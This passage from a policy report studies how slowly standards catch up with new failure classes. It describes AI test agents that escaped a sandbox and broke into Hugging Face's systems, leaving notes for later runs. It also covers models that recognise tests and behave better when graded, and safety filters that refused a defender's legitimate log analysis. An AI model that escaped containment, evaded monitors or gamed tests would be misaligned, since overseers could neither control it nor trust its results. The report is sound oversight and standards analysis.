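Several of the detailed recommendations match what went wrong at OpenAI. Developers should discard infrastructure after one use where possible, which would make it harder for agents to leave notes for later runs. They should restrict agents to an approved list of network addresses, and assume that agents will often find and exploit any weakness in the controls. They should decide in advance which signs count as an incident and how severe each one is, so that the person on call doesn't have to improvise.

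The agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. But Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI for this because there is too much data for people to read, Johnson reports. The experts Johnson cites favour a combination of human oversight, technical controls and AI monitors. The guidance also asks senior executives to hear the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

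### A short recognition delay and no required test

The recognition delay was 87 days, from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July to the guidance on 16 October. It was 92 days from Hugging Face's disclosure, which showed what an autonomous agent could do but not that the agent had come from a test. OpenAI staff had seen some of the behaviour in late May, about 20 weeks before the guidance.

NIST had already held a workshop on AI incidents, with more than 400 participants, on 14 May, two days after the first note appeared on OpenAI's server. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists harm from "unintended actions" among the subjects, alongside misuse and attacks on AI systems. Several companies' lists of dangers and the EU's Code of Practice also included loss of control. The new element was that the harm occurred during testing, whereas companies had tied many of their safeguards to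 release.

The testing delay had reached 137 days by 5 December and continues. All ten practices are voluntary, so a developer that ignores them breaks no rule and loses no certificate. They also set no result that a developer must achieve. The closest thing to a test is the advice to have people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them. A company that hired specialists for a month and one that asked an engineer to try for an afternoon could both truthfully report following it.

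The agencies have deferred severity scores for incidents and methods for using AI to attack the controls around critical systems. Without a common score, companies will set their own, and one could rate an escape as serious while another rates the same escape as trivial. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. A required test could build on OpenAI's measurement of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. A standard might, for example, give agents 1,000 unsolvable tasks in a sealed copy of a network and set a maximum number of attempts to leave it. The test would be hard to keep valid if models recognised the copy, but it would give outsiders a number to compare.

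### The organisations on the other side

The guidance is written mainly for the companies that train and test agents. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. This is partly unfair, since the agencies tell developers to set up a channel where affected outsiders can report incidents, and to coordinate with those outsiders afterwards. But both measures depend on the developer, and a victim that doesn't know whose agent is in its systems can't tell which company to contact. Hugging Face was in this position for days.

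Hugging Face also had trouble using AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran the downloadable model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. It advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need one. A benchmark that rewards every refusal of a hacking request would count the blocked requests as successes and so miss this problem.

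### Outside testers and the case for testing earlier

The joint guidance encourages developers to bring in independent auditors, but some people who do this work told Axios that they now get days with a model before release, down from weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Several testers often share one capped connection, so they run out of requests before finishing a large evaluation.

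Testing costs are also rising, partly because the older hacking tests have become too easy for models. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark, built on serious, unpublished security flaws. To do this responsibly, his team would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, before computing costs. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would have made other people's systems part of the test.

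Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says testers get short deadlines and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. Testers have to stay on good terms with the companies, much as a certification laboratory has to keep its vendors as clients. According to Johnson, critics think OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established security firms. OpenAI did bring in one, CrowdStrike, to check its findings on the breach, while METR and Redwood investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report.

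Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a capable model with bad aims can do harm before anyone considers releasing it. His organisation sells such tests, but the Hugging Face breach strongly supports his argument. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a test required only for release would not have covered it. The first notes on the message board were also written during training, two months before the breach.

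Earlier testing has difficulties too. A model changes throughout training, so a result from one week may not hold the next. Companies would also have to show outsiders their most secret work, and each additional test of a dangerous ability gives the model another chance to escape. Chan thinks earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and monitoring would all help, but that none of them solves the problem of containing a model much smarter than the people who built its sandbox.

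## How long the delays were and what shortened them

Three US agencies published guidance on runaway test agents 87 days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. FIPS 140 still requires no test for power analysis, which researchers published in 1999. The table uses the same milestones for all eight cases, counted to 5 December 2026.

| Failure class and standard | First demonstration | First mention | Recognition delay | First required test | Testing delay | Apparent prompt |
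|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured keys (ROCA), Common Criteria | October 2017 | No clear date | Unknown | No clear date | Unknown | Disclosure by outside researchers |
| Power analysis, FIPS 140 | August 1999 | May 2001 | 21 months | None | Over 27 years | Revision already under way |
| Unsafe driving without a fault, ISO 21448 | May 2016 | January 2019 | 32 months | None with a shared pass mark | Over 10 years | ISO 26262 covered only malfunctions |
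| Risks of general-purpose chatbots, NIST profile | November 2022 | July 2024 | 20 months | None | Over 4 years | Executive order with a deadline |
| Prompt injection, NIST taxonomy | September 2022 | January 2024 | 16 months | None | Over 4 years | Draft already open for comment |
| Manipulation, company frameworks | No agreed date | December 2023 | Unknown | None shared by the companies | Unknown | OpenAI's own forecast |
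| Sycophancy, OpenAI's release process | October 2023 | May 2025 | 18 months | None in a public standard | Over 3 years | Withdrawal of a GPT-4o update |
| Harm by agents during testing, US guidance | July 2026 | October 2026 | 87 days | None | Over 4 months | Breach of Hugging Face |

Six of the cases have a usable starting date. Their median recognition delay is about 19 months, and all six testing delays are still growing.

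Most of the starting dates are open to argument. Counting from the timing attacks of 1996 instead of power analysis makes the FIPS 140 delay 57 months, and counting from the Tempe crash shortens the driving delay to ten months. Another starting date, the release of ChatGPT, was a change in use rather than a failure. Researchers had documented sycophancy in 2022, a year before the paper used as the starting date here, and OpenAI staff noticed some of the agents' activity two months before the public heard of it.

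The delays for ROCA and manipulation are harder to measure. ROCA may have been a new form of an old danger, and the German certification body responded by planning a note in its reports rather than a new threat category. OpenAI listed persuasion as a forecast risk, so there was no first demonstration to count from.

The time taken to recognise a new failure class seems to have fallen, from 32 months for driving to less than three for agents, but the table exaggerates this trend. Because the table dates from December 2026, it can include a class that first appeared in July 2026 only if somebody recognised it within five months. Other classes from 2026 may take years to reach a standard, and they are missing from the table.

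### What differed between the cases

Somebody had foreseen most of these failures. Intelligence agencies worried about stray signals from cipher machines long before power analysis, Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and several AI companies listed loss of control before July 2026. The delays therefore arose more because the people who foresaw a danger were not the ones who wrote the tests than because nobody had imagined it. OpenAI, which did both, acted on its forecast fastest. But it dropped persuasion from its list 16 months later, so an entry based on a forecast may be easier to remove than one based on an accident.

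A way to measure a failure seems necessary but far from sufficient for a standard to require a test for it. A test for prompt injection has existed since June 2024, tests for sycophancy since 2023, and an international test for side channels since 2016, but none of the standards in the table requires them. The lack of a measure can still block a test, as it did when OpenAI moved some dangers to its research categories.

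Companies that would rather not pay for testing bear most of its cost. Vendors pay the laboratories that certify security products, and AI developers fund most tests of their own models. The people harmed when a test is missing, such as cardholders and pedestrians, have much less say in what the standard requires. Public institutes paid for some of the work on prompt injection, and NIST's centre published results 28 months after the first demonstrations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests giving insurers a larger role in writing AI standards. An insurer loses money if a client's product harms people, and it loses clients if its requirements are too heavy. This gives it a reason to look for a balance, but only for harms that the policy covers.

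The texts that came out fastest, on agents and prompt injection, aren't binding, while FIPS 140, which has the longest testing delay, is binding on federal agencies. Writers of a binding text have good reason to want more certainty, because a bad test can keep a sound product off the market. But these cases differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the delay comes from legal force.

An open draft, a public accident and a deadline seem to have shortened the time it took to recognize new kinds of failure. A government can set a deadline in advance. NIST had 270 days to write its profile of generative AI and finished on the last day, but the European standards bodies missed their deadline twice. The results may have differed because NIST could publish alone, while the European bodies needed many participants to agree.

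### How often standards miss a new kind of failure

The eight cases can't show how often standards miss a new class of failure, because this report includes only cases where a standard missed something. Eight misses could come from ten new classes or from a thousand. Calculating a rate would also require a count of the new classes that existing categories covered without trouble, and those are rarely recorded.

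Category turnover, the share of entries in a new edition that the previous edition lacked, is easier to measure. If a new edition replaces three of the 20 dangers on a list, its turnover is 15%.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes a list of the ten most critical security risks in applications that use large language models. The list is guidance and sets no pass marks, but it has had three editions of the same length. A team of nearly 500 experts wrote up 43 threats for the first edition and voted until ten remained (OWASP, 2023). Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* dates that edition to August 2023. It put prompt injection first, five months before NIST's finished taxonomy included it. The "2025" edition followed in November 2024 and the third in August 2026.

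| 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain |
| Excessive agency | Excessive agency | Excessive agency |
| Training data poisoning | Data and model poisoning | Data and model poisoning |
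| Insecure output handling | Improper output handling | Improper output handling |
| Model denial of service | Unbounded consumption | Unbounded consumption |
| Overreliance | Misinformation | Misinformation |
| Insecure plugin design | Partly under excessive agency | – |
| Model theft | Partly under unbounded consumption | – |
| – | System prompt leakage | Hidden context exposure |
| – | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Vector and embedding weaknesses |

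The table's information on where the dropped entries went comes from Pillar Security's *Strengthening LLM Security*. Six of the ten titles in the 2025 edition were new, but four of those were old entries that OWASP had renamed or widened. Turnover was therefore 60% by title but only 20% by substance. The two entirely new entries were system prompt leakage, in which a model reveals its developer's hidden instructions, and weaknesses in the databases that models use to look up documents.

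Even 20% may be too high, because the 2023 edition's examples of prompt injection already included an attacker who makes a model repeat its system prompt. If that counts as coverage, only the entry on databases was new and the turnover was 10%.

The 2026 edition kept all ten categories, reordered eight and renamed one, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The list therefore gained at most two substantively new entries in three years.

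Turnover understates how much the field changed. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry on prompt injection now also covers instructions hidden in images, audio and video, and ones that stay in a model's memory between sessions. This gives testers more to check but doesn't count as turnover. OWASP also put many of the newest risks in a separate top ten for AI agents, released in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). If we combine the two current lists into one list of 20, as many as half of the entries are new since 2024. The true share is lower because the lists overlap on subjects such as excessive agency.

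The length of a list also affects its turnover. In a list fixed at ten entries, each new entry must replace an existing one, so the smallest possible change is 10%. AIR-BENCH Live, which has no fixed length, added 21 detailed categories for a total of 335, a change of about 6%.

Turnover also doesn't measure dangers missing from both editions. Low turnover may mean that the risks are stable or that the authors aren't looking for new ones, and only evidence from outside the list can show which.

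### Ways to keep a standard current

FIPS 140-3 has a stable core and annexes that NIST can replace on its own within months. But the annex on side channels still lists no approved tests, so the quick procedure is of little use there until somebody decides which tests to add.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) proposes something similar for the EU AI Act. Developers would share experience and suggest new test methods in a repository beside the official standards, to fill the gap until the next update. The suggested methods would be only informative, meaning that companies could ignore them. Somebody would also have to maintain the repository, and the paper notes that a comparable OECD catalogue is out of date.

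The EU's Code of Practice instead requires companies to search for risks that nobody has listed. The best evidence that such a duty is needed is that most companies' own frameworks described almost no such search. Hardly any evidence yet shows whether the duty works, because enforcement began only in August 2026. Its main drawback is that each company judges its own findings.

A provisional document can describe a new danger before the full standard is ready. ISO published its provisional specification on driving functions 41 months before the full standard, and manufacturers could use it in the meantime. Publishing early meant weak requirements, since only the objectives of each step were binding.

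Expiry dates make old products face new requirements. FIPS 140 certificates typically run for five years, but AI systems can change within weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers often change their systems without giving outside testers early access to update their assessments. It recommends more automated measurement by third parties, which would be cheap enough to repeat after each change. A certificate could also lapse when its conditions no longer hold, as an American airworthiness certificate does if the owner fails to maintain the aircraft according to the rules. deVadoss (2026) makes this comparison in *Conformance as a Distribution* and argues that a stated expiry date would also help courts, because a company that kept running a system past the date would have breached a duty set out in its own filing.

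Frequent renewal also gives bad systems more chances to pass by mistake. If a test wrongly passes a bad system 5% of the time, a developer who submits 24 bad versions has a 71% chance of getting at least one through. In simulations, deVadoss compared three ways of handling 24 renewals in which about 30% of the versions were exactly at the failure limit and counted as unacceptable.

| Method | Good versions that passed | Runs with at least one wrong pass |
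|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same test | 94% | 23% |
| Halve the permitted error each time | 21% | 1% |
| Earn back some permitted error with each pass | 92% | 34% |

Halving the error gives the strongest protection but soon rejects nearly everything. The last method limits the expected share of certificates that are wrong, whatever the mix of versions. deVadoss thinks this is arguably the figure a regulator cares about, but leaves the choice between the methods open as a policy judgment. In this simulation, however, simply repeating the test did slightly better on both measures, so the last method's only advantage over it is the guarantee.

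### Letting incidents change the list

For its 2026 edition, OWASP checked its experts' votes against incident data for the first time. According to Invicti, the data covered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

Suppose experts give one risk 100 points and another 20, while their scores from incident data are 10 and 90. The combined scores are 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 = 77.5 and 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 90 = 37.5. Including the incident data narrows the gap from 80 points to 40, but the first risk still ranks higher.

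The expert ranking and the incident data disagreed most about prompt injection and misinformation. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP attributes this to companies defending against it so heavily that few successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, and NIST's centre achieved an 81% success rate in January 2025, which shows that a determined attacker could get through. But a low count could also mean that attacks are rare or seldom reported. Misinformation was near the top in the incident data, but experts ranked it near the bottom, perhaps because many of them still pictured a person reading a wrong answer rather than an agent acting on one.

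Incident data are therefore most useful for drawing attention to risks that experts underrate, but using them to justify deleting an entry is dangerous. They also become available only after the harm has occurred, and someone has to sort them. A classifier that must put every incident into one of ten existing categories cannot identify a new category.

Incident counts can also mislead people about whether a remedy is worth its cost. deVadoss simulated a system whose failure rate rises from 2% to 8%, with a safer fallback, such as a human, that fails 1% of the time. Switching to the fallback when a monitor raised an alarm cut the average number of failures in 2,000 tasks from 100 to 84. But if using the fallback for one task costs more than 7% of what a failure costs, the switch loses more than it saves, and a regulator who saw only the incident count would still consider it an improvement.

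### Certifying a failure rate

A standard can also leave the kinds of failure open and limit how often a system fails. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose this for high-risk AI. Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. For a car's emergency braking camera, the certification would work like this:

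1. A regulator publicly sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions it applies to, such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise.
2. A tester takes images that the system classifies correctly and makes many small random changes to each, within that range.
3. For every altered image, the tester records how confident the system is in its best wrong answer, and checks whether these scores follow a bell curve.
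4. If they do, the curve gives the probability that a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure.
5. The tester averages these probabilities over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is within the regulator's limit.

The test doesn't require access to the inside of the model, and anyone can repeat it. The scheme also separates the political decision about how much risk to accept from the technical work of measuring it. Many standards currently leave both to the company.

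The estimate depends largely on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. Suppose the wrong answers for one image have an average score of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score above 0.50 counts as a failure. That limit is six standard deviations above the average, so under a bell curve a score would exceed it about once in a billion tries. A tester could reach this estimate from 1,000 altered images without seeing one that came close to failing. But suppose that one alteration in 100,000, perhaps a reflection in a particular spot, causes a failure. A sample of 1,000 would miss it 99% of the time, and the true failure rate would be 10,000 times the estimate.

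The margin in the last step is a more basic obstacle. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, which at 99% confidence gives a margin of

√(ln 100 / 2n)

for n images. A limit of one in a thousand needs at least 2.3 million images, which is feasible. A limit of one in a billion needs about 2.3 × 10^18, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. At a million images a second, the test would take some 73,000 years. The paper notes that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance but doesn't give this figure. Its braking example illustrates the procedure and includes no test of a real system. The aviation limit also applies to an hour of use, while the test measures failures per image, so somebody would have to convert one into the other.

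The scores for language models often don't follow a bell curve, and when they don't, the formal guarantee does not hold. In one check with random typing errors, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact figures. That error is small enough for a limit of a few per cent but far too large for a limit of one in a billion. The method also excludes deliberate attacks, so it would not have covered power analysis or prompt injection.

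### Why the guarantee depends on the conditions

A failure rate is an average over a particular mix of conditions. Suppose a braking system fails in 0.1% of emergencies in clear weather and 4% in fog. In a region where 5% of emergencies happen in fog, the overall rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.295%,

which meets a limit of 0.5%. On a coast where the share is 30%, the same system fails 1.27% of the time, more than twice the limit, although nobody has changed it.

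If testers know the new mix of conditions, they can correct for it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests sorting test cases into classes and weighting each class by how often it should occur in real use, though it says that modelling those frequencies seems impossible at first sight. Weighting can't account for conditions that nobody tested. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a material change in conditions immediately invalidates the certified rate. They want the car to detect such a change and fall back to a safe manoeuvre.

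Testing against ordinary limits takes a manageable number of trials. By the rule of three, 600 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.5%. But a good system with a true failure rate of 0.25% would pass this test only 22% of the time. To pass such a system 95% of the time, and a system at the limit only 5% of the time, a tester needs about 6,300 trials and must allow some failures.

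Developers may also choose favourable conditions for certification, as Microsoft did when it certified Windows for a "non-hostile" community of users. deVadoss simulated developers who could declare any mix of conditions. Of the systems whose true failure rate was too high, 46% got a certificate, compared with 0.2% when developers declared the mix honestly. A large enough penalty for any gap between the declared mix and actual use brought the share back to about 0.2%. To impose that penalty, the regulator would need usage data, for example from cloud companies or app stores.

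A system that recognises tests causes a similar problem. In one of these simulations, the limit on the failure rate was 5% and the system's true rate was 6%. If the system recognised every test and cut its failures by 60% in them, it passed 74% of the time. deVadoss proposes drawing the tests from real use. The auditor secretly picks which cases to grade, publishes an encrypted record of the choice beforehand, and reveals it afterwards. The system can't behave better on the graded cases because it can't tell which they are, and the auditor can't swap them later. This method suits a chatbot that gives wrong answers much better than an agent that might break into another company, because any failure would happen in real use.

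An average can also hide a high failure rate among a small group of users. If 1% of users face a failure rate of 15% and everyone else 2%, a 400-case audit with a 5% limit would pass the system 85% of the time. A separate guarantee for that 1% would take about 31,200 cases in all. deVadoss calculated and simulated these results using invented rates and tested no real AI system, but the results show why a certificate needs to state its conditions as well as its failure rate.

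### The case for slow standards

Legal scholars call the tendency of technology to outrun the rules for it the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, discussed it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), where he said that regulators traditionally look at safety and effectiveness, while new technologies also raise questions of privacy and autonomy. By his account, faster procedures alone would not solve the problem, because regulators also lack a category for some of the issues.

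Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, questions the image of a race, because it treats law and technology as two things whose progress can be measured. She divides the trouble into four problems, each of which has a counterpart in standards:

- **A new activity may need its own rules.** New York and California wrote laws for companion chatbots.
- **Nobody is sure how an old rule applies.** Vendors and evaluators argued for years over the Orange Book's "named objects".
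- **An old rule covers too much or too little.** FIPS 140-1 checked that a chip encrypted correctly but ignored its power use.
- **The reason for a rule has disappeared.** A test that every model passes no longer separates careful developers from careless ones.

Speed helps with some of these more than others. Uncertainty can be resolved by a quick, authoritative interpretation without a new edition. Bennett Moses also doubts that lawmakers can solve the problem with technology-neutral language, and puts more weight on the agencies, courts and law reform bodies that keep rules working as technology changes. Experts who worked on the EU's Code made much the same point when they complained that nobody was responsible for tracking the AI frontier.

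Other critics think the gap is partly desirable. Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) traces some of the worry to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society can only react. American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged, Part 1* points out that regulators need time to learn what a technology does, and that some inventions fail before any rule is necessary. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, arguing that hasty laws protect established companies, discourage experiments and replace durable legal principles with brittle rules. These arguments are strongest against bans and licences, and much weaker against adding a paragraph to a list of dangers, which is easy to reverse.

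Stable tests also make results comparable. If a model scores 90% one year and its successor scores 85% after the editors have replaced a fifth of the questions, nobody can tell whether the new model is worse or the test is harder. Testers can run the old questions alongside the new ones, but that costs more. *Between Supply and Demand*, on information technology standards, treats frequent change as a problem in itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that AI evaluations almost always take place under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, so there is less comparability to protect so far.

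A slow procedure gives people time to notice a change and object to it. Companies revise their safety frameworks without one, and often don't say clearly what they changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions and checked whether the company's own account would tell a reader what had changed. The account did not clearly disclose 64% of the material changes, and it gave no indication at all of 30%. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

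An AI model did the first round of coding. Zhu reviewed about a third of it in detail, and no other person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu proposes listing every changed commitment as a remedy. A company could publish that list on the day of the revision, so this is a better argument for disclosure than for delay.

A slow process may also protect a standard from fashion and lobbying. OWASP (2024) says it added system prompt leakage to its 2025 list partly because its community had strongly requested it. The project's sponsors include companies that sell AI security products. Nothing suggests that these companies bought a place on the list, but a vote among volunteers has fewer safeguards than a ballot of national standards bodies. Politicians can also take advantage of a standard that is easy to change. The White House told NIST to remove misinformation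 from its risk framework, and it would find it harder to change an international standard this way.

A proposal in Lawfare would keep some of this protection without leaving old rules in place forever. It would limit how long each rule lasts, so that somebody has to defend it again. The EU's experience suggests that taking a long time to make rules doesn't by itself keep lobbyists out. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to publication, and Levy and Perl cite legal research that attributes broad exemptions in its rules on high-risk systems to industry lobbying.
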